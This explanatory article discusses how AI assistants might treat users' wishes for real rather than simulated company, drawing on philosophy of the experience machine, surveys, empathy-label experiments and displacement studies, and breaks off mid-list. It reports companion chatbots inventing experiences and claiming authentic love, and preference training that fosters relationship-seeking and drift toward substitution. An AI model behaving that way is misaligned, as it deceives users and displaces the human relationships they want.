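# How AI assistants should handle users' preferences for real over simulated experience

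## What is a preference for real over simulated experience?

A preference for real over simulated experience is a wish to experience some part of life firsthand even when an artificial version is available. For example, a person may want human friends, real events and actual forests rather than simulated ones. This preference is much older than computers, but it now matters in practice for AI assistants, which are conversational programs such as ChatGPT. These and related programs can provide company, scenes and landscapes on request, and people also tell AI assistants what they want from their lives.

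Suppose a user tells an assistant in September that they would like to see their friends more. One evening in November, the user writes that the week has been long and asks the assistant to keep them company until bedtime. The assistant can do that well, but the conversation will also take up an evening when the user might have called someone. The assistant can't tell from the message whether the user has changed their mind, has no friend free that night, or is putting off seeing friends even though they still want to.

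### Authenticity, other people and nature

A preference for real experience can reflect at least three attachments. People attached to authenticity want what they experience to be true. They want a photograph of a storm to show one that happened, and a letter of condolence to come from someone who was sorry. Philosophers examine this attachment with the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user the experience of any life they liked. People attached to relationships want friends who have lives of their own, who can be busy, hurt or pleased, and who chose to be with them. People attached to nature want to be outdoors among living things, even in mud and bad weather, rather than see them on a screen.

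A person can hold any one of these preferences without the others. Friends who meet every Sunday in an online fantasy game care about each other's company and very little about whether the game's world is real. A reader who is content with little company may still feel cheated on learning that a memoir was made up. A birdwatcher may go out at dawn to avoid people, then happily chat with a program on the bus home. Products can also satisfy one preference without another. For example, a live camera at a waterhole shows real events but leaves the viewer indoors.

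If the assistant in the November request is completely honest about being a program, the user believes nothing false, so the evening does not violate authenticity in this narrow sense. But the user still spends it without their friends, and telling someone they are talking to an AI does not help if they wanted human company.

A person can also prefer the real thing and still use an imitation, because a preference ranks options and the top one may be out of reach. Someone who cannot leave bed may most want to be in a real forest and still be glad of a virtual one. Other people prefer the imitation, at least for some purposes. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed thirteen people with AI companions. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent (autistic or with ADHD), and the interviewees described this as a key reason why the companions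 worked for them. If such a person has no contrary wish, asking an AI for an evening's company doesn't conflict with any of their preferences.

### Terms

A *simulated substitute* is an artificial experience that a person uses in place of a real one, as when the November user chats with an assistant instead of ringing a friend. A *supplement* is an artificial experience that a person uses alongside a real one or to reach it, as when the same user asks the assistant to help word a dinner invitation. The same chatbot can be both, depending on how the person uses it. Five of the thirteen people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had human partners as well as AI companions, and all but one of the partners knew. Even a companion used alongside a human relationship can cause *displacement*, which is the loss of time or closeness with other people, or of time outdoors, because a technology takes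 its place. For example, one partner may spend an hour with the chatbot that the couple used to spend talking.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, such as the September remark about friends. A *revealed preference* is what their choices suggest they want. If the user spends twenty evenings out of thirty with the chatbot, an observer might infer they like it better than going out. Each is weak evidence alone, because people say what they think they ought to want, and they choose things because they are tired or their friends live far away. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of how people discuss their use of chatbots, records both kinds of evidence. Many of the people it covers turned to AI for company when other support fell short, and some still urged having more relationships with humans than with AI.

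*Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of a choice or habit after informed thought about it. The user might look back over the month, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the evenings, and decide that two a week with the chatbot suit them well. *Paternalism* is overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. An assistant would be acting paternalistically if it refused the November request outright, or if it quietly gave duller replies, hoping the user would go out.

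*Engagement* is how much and how often people use a product. A typical measure is messages per day, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports was 50% higher six months after users signed up than at the start. This number can rise because people get more help or because they keep chatting for companionship. An assistant that helps arrange a dinner in three messages also scores lower on this measure than one that chats for hours.

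*Preference training* means training a model to produce replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. If raters comparing replies to a lonely user consistently prefer an offer to stay and talk over a suggestion to call a sister, the trained model will offer to stay more often. Such training can produce *relationship-seeking behaviour*, in which a model invites a personal bond, for example by writing "I missed you today". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure in this category. *Drift toward substitution* is a growing tendency, over a conversation or across model versions, to offer the simulated substitute where the user wants the real thing. For example, an assistant might ask about the user's friends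 at eight o'clock and by eleven be proposing another evening of chat tomorrow.

### Where people meet the choice

Companion chatbots are products designed to provide company. Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026) describes them as built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship, whereas an ordinary assistant serves a task. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* names Replika, Character.ai and Nomi as popular services and lists human-like avatars, adjustable personalities and long-term memory as their usual features. The market extends beyond English, and Ruchica S's *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* describes Indian services that advertise conversation in Hindi, cultural familiarity and affordable subscriptions.

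However, defining companion chatbots by their design misses much of how people use them. Here, *companion chatbot* means any conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a break-up every night is using one. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants increasingly run on the same agent architectures (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks), so only the relational purpose, and the settings that serve it, distinguish a companion. The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which Lee and colleagues studied, has more than 75,000 members, and the companions they discuss run mainly on ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT histories analysed in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people treated the system as a companion less often than as an assistant or adviser, but the share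 of companion use rose gradually, and a high percentage of those conversations concerned mental health.

An assistant needs memory to connect the September remark to the November request. Kirk and colleagues built a simple version of such memory for a month-long trial of conversations with AI. After each session, a language model summarised the transcript, including facts about the participant, their preferences and emotions, and any advice the AI had given. The researchers then added the summary to the AI's instructions for the next session. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants with the memory version gave an average of 83.6, compared with 33.0 for those without it. An assistant without memory would receive the November request with no knowledge of the September remark. One with this kind of memory may have the user's wish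 in its instructions, and what it does with that wish depends partly on its developer's rules.

In late 2026, people became able to move around inside generated scenes and landscapes. Google's Veo already generated video with sound. Its newer Genie 4 is a world model, a system that predicts how a whole environment will change from moment to moment, including the effects of gravity and other forces, much as a language model predicts the next word. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* explains that the user supplies text or an image and receives a photorealistic world to explore and alter in real time. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that only selected testers could use the model when Google announced it on 28 October 2026. It also reported realistic physics, human movement and, for the first time in one of Google's real-time world models, generated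 sound. Three weeks later, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that Google was opening the model to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, so an eligible subscriber who misses the woods can describe a forest and explore it the same evening.

### How many people use AI for company

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before their trial in 2025. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Younger people did it more, and heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have done it. Most had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship. These two percentages cover only the people who reported some such use, who could choose more than one product, according to the *Frontier AI Trends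 Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study. Fewer than one in twenty of all the adults surveyed had therefore used a dedicated companion.

The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. But everyone in it had signed up through Prolific, an online recruitment service for paid research, for a study that involved talking to an AI, so the national figure may well be lower than 33%.

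A newer survey found a similar number in a different group. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, reports that 31% of people who use language models at least weekly turned to them for personal and emotional support, and that a quarter at least occasionally used them for meaningful conversation. The Oxford Internet Institute announced these results in July in *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). The 31% leaves out everyone who uses AI rarely or never, so comparing it with the earlier survey can't tell us whether the habit has grown or shrunk. Electronic Specifier reports a much higher figure for young adults. In a survey by the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, four in five people aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion at least once.

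In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer users, in a study running to July 2025, and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Games and role-play made up another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. David Deming, one of the researchers, wrote in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that the result contradicts a *Harvard Business Review* article, which had used posts in online forums to rank therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI.

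The 33% and the 1.9% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of messages. If a hundred people each send ten messages a day, they send 7,000 a week. If 33 of them each send four messages a week about their feelings or relationships, those 132 messages are 1.9% of the total. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found the same pattern in a single sample of 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. About four in five had ever used AI for social purposes, but relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of the conversations collected.

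| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Use counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults surveyed | Company or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK weekly users of language models | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Active US ChatGPT users | Any social use, ever | about 80% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same users' conversations | Relationships or personal reflection | 3.2% |
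| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT messages | Relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |

The way the researchers sorted messages widens the gap. Deming explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that a model assigned each message to exactly one of 24 topics, using the ten preceding messages as context. These topics don't capture motives, so someone who discusses a recipe with ChatGPT because they hate eating alone would probably count under cooking. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 11% of messages fall into a broader class, "Expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* defines it as voicing views or feelings without seeking information or action. That class is too broad to measure companionship, and the 1.9% is probably too narrow. The message data also leave out dedicated companion apps.

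Even 1.9% is more than 47 million messages a day, based on the daily total of 2.5 billion that United Nations University cites. The share may have changed since mid-2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, the share of posts expressing attachment to AI or companionship with it rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to 3.8% in April 2025, and the share about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. People who post about a chatbot are not typical of those who use one, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

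## Why do people want the real thing?

In "The Experience Machine," a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick introduced the imaginary device that philosophers use to examine people's attachment to authenticity. Its users would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life.

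### The experience machine

Nozick designed his experience machine so that people would have no practical reasons to refuse it. Customers pick two years' worth of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to pick the next two years. While in the tank, they believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick reasoned that anyone who still refuses must care about something besides how their life feels from the inside.

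Nozick suggested three things people might care about. They want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them, and a person in the tank who seems to nurse a sick friend has not nursed anybody. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought there was no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine limits its users to a world made by people, and many want to stay open to something deeper.

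Nozick then imagined further machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine would turn people into the sort of person they wished to be. A result machine would produce whatever results they would have achieved in the world. He still found the machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. He concluded that perhaps people want to live actively, in contact with reality.

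Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism were true, a lifetime of programmed pleasure would be better for someone than an ordinary life, and they would have no self-interested reason to refuse it.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick added a case without a machine. Imagine that your child grows up to have a deeply satisfying life based entirely on deceptions. Friends and critics only pretend to admire your child's art, a partner who seems faithful has secret affairs, and your grandchildren hide their loathing for your child. Few parents would wish for this life, however good it felt. Nozick argued that people enjoy being loved because they think they are loved, and they want that belief to be true. This case is closer to everyday AI than the experience machine is, since a chatbot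 can praise a poem that nobody has admired.

Nozick wrote in 1989 that a temporary visit to the experience machine might teach people something, and that its pleasures could be quite acceptable in limited doses. His argument is about spending a whole life there, so it does not show that an evening with a chatbot is a mistake.

### What the argument needs

The argument can refute hedonism only by moving from what people choose to what is good for them. The first two premises below roughly follow *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), and the third comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

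1. When people set aside their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to a life in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation for reality mattering to so many people is that contact with it is good for people in itself.

The third step is an inference, not a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. Researchers can test the first premise by asking people, and the second by changing the scenario and seeing whether the answers still favor the real option.

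### What people choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who answered, 66 (84%) preferred reality, but many gave reasons that have little to do with reality's value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the scenario, for example because they worried that the machine might break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years.

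Felipe De Brigard suspected a more general cause, *status quo bias*, which is the tendency to keep things as they are even without a good reason. Nozick's readers start out in reality, so this bias would lead them to refuse the machine whether or not they cared about reality. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), De Brigard therefore reversed the choice. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, then asked whether they wanted to unplug.

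The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. Among students who heard nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. When De Brigard told students they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% chose to return. When he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

The Monaco result is good evidence that familiarity matters. Life in Monaco was both real and luxurious, so people who wanted pleasure and people who wanted reality both had a reason to leave the machine, yet half of the students stayed. The prison result mostly shows that people will not accept misery for the sake of reality. But status quo bias can't explain why some students gave up the only life they knew for one they had been told nothing about. Many of them probably did care about living in reality. Each group had only 24 students, so the true percentages could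 easily be 20 points higher or lower.

The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011). Students who leave the machine would lose everyone they have ever known and every familiar place. Wanting to keep particular people is reasonable, and it would produce the same answers as a bias toward the status quo.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by making both options equally familiar. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Of 77 students, 55% said the machine would be best for him.

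That is about 40 percentage points more than the share who would enter Nozick's machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) used intermediate scenarios to break down the gap. Removing irrelevant factors, such as doubts about how well the machine works, accounted for 16 points, having people choose for a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a past split between reality and the machine for another 12.

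Only the split past isolates the effect of the status quo, and the evidence for that effect is weak. In a 2011 version of the survey, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a split past, compared with 48% of 93 for a stranger without one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. In the 2012 survey, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one found almost half the time.

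Weijers's scenario also makes life in the machine much more fun. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote it so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people recruited online (90%) chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.

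A harder problem is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. Even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true should choose reality when they lose nothing by it, in case reality matters. This is called the freebie problem, and because of it, Rowland's survey can show that people give reality some weight but not how much.

Rowland's explanation, which fits both surveys, is that many people may think reality and pleasure are both good for them, and be willing to give up reality for a large enough gain in pleasure. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people said they would enter an experience machine, but 53% said they would take a pill that made them feel better without changing their perception of the world. People seem less put off by artificial pleasure when they can keep their contact with the world, although the two scenarios also differ in other ways.

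*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) suggests that much of people's wish for reality is a wish to be with other people. Weijers described a machine that serves one person and supplies enhanced copies of their favourite people. Of 140 American adults, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in it. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached. Staying in reality would then mean living without them, and 68% said they should accept.

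| Survey | Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine or stay out | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Choose for Boris; the machine is more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Choose for Boris; both lives equally happy | 81 | 90% |
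| Weijers, 2019 | Enter a machine without family or friends | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2019 | The same, after family and friends have entered theirs | 101 | 32% |

These surveys undermine the claim that nearly everyone would refuse the machine, but they don't show that reality is worthless to people, as De Brigard's later title, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), might suggest. Even when the machine was far more enjoyable and neither option was more familiar, 45% chose reality for Boris. Researchers have not established why. Some of these people may value truth, others may want to act in the world, and others may distrust machines despite the instructions.

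### Is "simulated" a fair word?

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real, contrary to Nozick's thought experiment, which treats whatever happens inside the machine as unreal. In Chalmers's view, a virtual tree is a digital object, a pattern of data in a computer. He argues that such an object exists whether or not anyone is looking at it, and that it can affect users and other virtual objects.

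For Chalmers, however, a virtual tree can be a real object without being a real tree. He accepts that a virtual kitten is not a genuine kitten, but holds that a virtual calculator is a genuine calculator because it does the sums, and that two people who meet in a virtual café have a genuine conversation. He adds that Nozick's experience machine is a poor model of virtual reality. Its users are deceived and alone, and their experiences are chosen in advance, whereas people in a virtual world can know where they are, make their own choices and meet others.

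Whether a chatbot can be a friend depends on whether simulated friendship is real friendship, in the way that simulated arithmetic is real arithmetic. John Danaher argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that a robot could be a friend even by Aristotle's demanding standard, which requires that friends share values, wish each other well, are honest about who they are, meet roughly as equals and do many different things together. He answers the objection that a robot doesn't really wish anyone well by arguing that we can't look inside human friends either. We judge that they care from how they behave over time, so a robot that consistently behaved the same way would give us the same grounds for thinking it cared.

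He also points out that human friends are often unequal and often share only a few activities. A robot that fell short of the ideal could still be useful or pleasant company and could complement human friendships.

One weakness in this argument is that we have evidence besides behaviour. When a colleague drives across town to sit with you in hospital, the trip suggests that they care, partly because they gave up an evening and could have stayed at home. A developer can train a chatbot to write caring messages, and as far as we know the chatbot gives up nothing by writing one more, so the same words are weaker evidence of care when they come from a chatbot. That doesn't prove no machine could care, and future systems might provide better evidence.

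#### Deception

In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow argued that elderly owners of robot pets can benefit greatly from them only if they deceive themselves about what the pets are. He believed that people have a duty to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong to design products that encourage self-deception.

The argument is strongest against products that encourage false beliefs, as some companion chatbots do. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that invented experiences and acted as if they lived in the same world. One companion told a participant that its existence was "simply the truth", and others assured people that their love was authentic.

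Sparrow's objection is weaker when users know exactly what they are talking to and enjoy it anyway. But knowing the facts doesn't stop people from having social feelings. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells a story from the 1960s about Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early chatbot called ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and surely knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room so she could have privacy.

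#### Reciprocity and investment

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that sociable machines offer the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship. She thinks a machine can act affectionate but cannot feel affection. If she is right, even a user who isn't deceived is missing something, because no one is there to care about them.

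Some of the young adults interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025) liked having an AI companion that was always available but found its replies predictable or shallow. One said, "I control the interaction with AI completely." *The Real Her?* concludes that this control makes the relationship less reciprocal. People value a friend's company partly because the friend could have refused the invitation and chose to accept it.

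Relationship science, the psychology of close relationships, offers more specific tests. Kirk and colleagues take three common features of relationships from it. Partners are interdependent, so what each does affects how things turn out for the other. They are irreplaceable, because the relationship would lose its character with someone else in it. The relationship is also continuous, because earlier interactions influence later ones.

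A chatbot with memory can provide continuity, and a user may come to feel that it's irreplaceable. Interdependence is harder to provide, because the chatbot's replies can affect how the user's week goes, but there is no good evidence that the user's actions make anything better or worse for the chatbot.

Investment is similarly one-sided. In the psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model, people become more committed to a relationship as they put in time and effort and build shared memories, all of which they would lose if it ended. People with AI companions invest in this way. Lee and colleagues found that when an update changes a companion, users write instructions to preserve its behaviour and move it to another platform. Today's chatbots have nothing comparable to lose. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to be needed, though it may not matter to someone who wants a place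 to think aloud.

Kirk and colleagues nevertheless argue that the relationship matters mainly because of how the user perceives it, and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant. This is a reasonable way to study effects, since one-sided attachments can change how people feel and act. But it doesn't answer Turkle, because someone who wants a friend to care about them wants more than to feel cared about.

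#### People who reject the label

Many people in AI relationships dislike language that makes the relationship sound fake. The communities that Lee and colleagues worked with objected even to the word "user", which they felt diminished the validity of their experience, so the researchers wrote "individuals" instead. But people can value a relationship with an AI and still be careful about claiming that the AI is conscious. The researchers had to cut questions about how human the companions seemed from the survey versions they posted in two forums, because the questions raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious.

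*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimate relationships with AI, describes authenticity as developing gradually. A companion may first feel real because it is part of someone's daily routine. It may feel more real when it seems to echo their personal history, and one participant described feeling that they had found a soulmate. Some people eventually ask whether it matters that the companion is artificial if the experience feels real.

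Much of the experience of talking to a chatbot is real. The conversation takes place, the advice may be good, and a person who feels calmer really is calmer. "Simulated" fairly describes specific parts, such as a holiday the chatbot claims to have taken or a longing it has given no good evidence of feeling. Calling a chatbot a simulated substitute for a friend does not imply that the user's feelings are false or that the time was wasted.

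### The same words under a different label

Experiments can test how much people care about who wrote a message. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In a typical study, participants described a recent emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive. They also reported more positive feelings, such as comfort, and fewer negative ones, such as annoyance.

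In the first study, which had 725 participants, empathy ratings were 0.34 standard deviations higher under the human label, a modest effect. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about six times in ten, compared with five in ten if the label had no effect. Participants generally rated the replies as empathic under either label.

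Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated this study with a different AI model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025). She recruited 348 people and analysed the answers of 272, excluding the rest mostly for failing an attention check. The difference in empathy was somewhat larger, at 0.47 standard deviations. Zhao also asked about mutual warmth, energy and trust, for which the average was 77.6 out of 100 with the human label and 69.7 with the AI label.

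The effect depends on what kind of empathy the reply expresses. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that showed an understanding of their feelings almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. They rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher when these were labeled as human. Zhao found a similar pattern. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine understands them, but much less willing to believe that it feels for them.

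In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people also found replies labeled as human less empathic and supportive when they thought an AI had helped write them. Zhao's smaller study did not confirm this, but its results were too imprecise to rule it out.

These experiments resemble Rowland's survey because the researchers kept the words the same and changed only the supposed source. They show that part of the comfort comes from believing that a person wrote the message. They don't refute hedonism, because participants who believed this also felt better, and a hedonist can say that the better feeling is all that matters. An AI could provide more comfort by pretending to be human, but it would then be deceiving the people who most wanted a human reply.

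#### When AI writes better replies

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) may seem to contradict these results. Across four experiments, 556 participants read about other people's experiences and compared replies from AI and humans. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those from selected humans, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from the AI.

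The findings differ because Rubin and colleagues compared identical AI replies under different labels, while Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared replies written by AI with replies written by humans. Participants in the Ovsyannikova study were also judging replies to somebody else. An AI can write a better message than a human and still lose some of that advantage when the recipient learns that an AI wrote it.

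In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (*PNAS*, 2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who people believed wrote it. Participants described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers varied the label separately, so some labels were false. AI replies made participants feel more heard than human replies, but participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Raters found that the AI offered emotional support more consistently, while people were quicker to give practical suggestions.

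#### Whether people will wait

Rubin and colleagues also had participants choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, because ratings don't show what people would give up for a human reply. Many chose to wait. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks. Those who chose the human reply expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a fast answer or were curious.

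Some participants even chose to wait for a person who would read their story but not reply. They can't have been hoping for better advice, so their choice is some of the clearest evidence that people value being read by another person for its own sake.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht found the same split between ratings and choices across four studies (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 2026). A developer who looked only at ratings might conclude that people want AI to comfort them, even though many of them would choose a human if they could.

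These preferences may not last. Most of the exchanges were brief and involved strangers, and Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes the need for research on longer-term support. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year might react differently to the label. Attitudes to AI may also change as people get used to it.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to an earlier argument by Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, makes the further objection that a chatbot's support might help someone who gives it a low rating. Similarly, a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child recognises it as genuine, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. The label experiments measure what people value and feel in the moment, not what will help them over time.

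### Respecting either preference

An assistant can take a user's wish seriously without settling these disputes. A hospital kitchen gives a vegetarian patient a vegetarian meal without deciding whether it is wrong to eat meat. An assistant should treat a user's wish to see more of their friends the same way, because it concerns how the user wants to live their own life. This holds even if Chalmers is right that virtual objects are real, or Danaher is right that a robot could be a friend, because someone can accept both arguments and still want to have dinner with their sister.

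A possible bias behind someone's wish for the real thing isn't enough reason to dismiss that wish. If you had grown up in another town, you would probably have different friends and want to keep those instead, but you still have good reason to care about the friends you have.

In the surveys, many people who value reality would still trade some of it for enough enjoyment or relief, so an assistant shouldn't read too much into a general remark. A user who says they prefer real friends may still want to chat with an AI sometimes.

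Users who prefer the simulation deserve the same respect. In Weijers's 2019 survey, 42% of people would have entered the machine for good, which is too many to dismiss as confused. An assistant would be acting paternalistically if it steered contented users away from AI company on the grounds that contact with reality is important whether or not people want it. Nozick believed this, but philosophers still dispute it. Some theories of well-being hold that a good life is one in which people get what they want. If so, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who want to be in the machine would be better off inside it.

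Some people may choose a simulation because their real life is going badly. In his 2018 survey analysis, Weijers found that people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to enter the machine. He tested many possible predictors and had not yet corrected for that, so the link could be a coincidence. If the link is real, an assistant should be ready to help such users improve their situation when they want that. It should not treat their preference as a symptom or withhold company they find comforting.

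## Does AI use displace time with other people?

According to the displacement hypothesis, time spent with a technology partly replaces time people would have spent with each other. Researchers tested this for internet use in the 1990s and later for social media. AI makes the hypothesis more plausible, because someone can have a long conversation with a chatbot without anyone else. But AI could also increase time with other people, since someone who finishes a report early with ChatGPT's help may have time to meet a friend.

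People were already talking to each other less before chatbots became popular. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed sound recordings of daily life from 22 studies. She found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a 28% drop in total, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. A further decline since then wouldn't by itself show that AI is responsible.

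### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence for displacement comes from an experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

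Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went two weeks without AI than in the one-day group. This is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the two-week group would be less lonely about 53% of the time.

The two-week group also met people in person more often (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and felt slightly more supported. In daily reports, they interacted with more people than the other group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising also widened, although the average difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers detected no change in working hours.

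They also found no effect on mood or wider well-being, and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found little change in well-being. People can apparently see more of each other and feel a little less lonely without becoming noticeably happier within two weeks.

Few of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for company, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. AI use therefore seems able to displace time with other people even when it isn't a source of companionship. Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues, where they would normally have asked an AI, so getting practical help also meant having a conversation with someone.

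About 42% of the written answers from the two-week group described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. Only 8% explicitly mentioned turning to other people instead of AI for help or company. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention during conversations.

The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, but didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day.

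Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered a further survey. The two-week group was still less lonely than the other group, now by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They also said they were using AI less than the other group was. ChatGPT records shared by some participants also showed lower use, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The lasting benefit may therefore come from lighter use, from friendships people had resumed, or from both.

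Several features of the experiment call for caution. The researchers designed it to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, and studies tend to be imprecise when the effects they find are much smaller than that target. Participants knew how long they had to give up AI, and those who managed the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with under $6 for one day. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were its least lonely members, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. However, the researchers got similar results after correcting for drop-out.

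### A year on Character.ai

People who use AI mainly for company might show more displacement. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.ai, where people chat with user-created AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how far they treated the chatbots as companions, and how much they told the chatbots about themselves.

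The results are consistent with the idea that sustained AI use reduces time with other people, and that this in turn lowers well-being.

1. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. A difference of one standard deviation at the start predicted a difference of 0.43 at follow-up.
2. At follow-up, people who were one standard deviation higher in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
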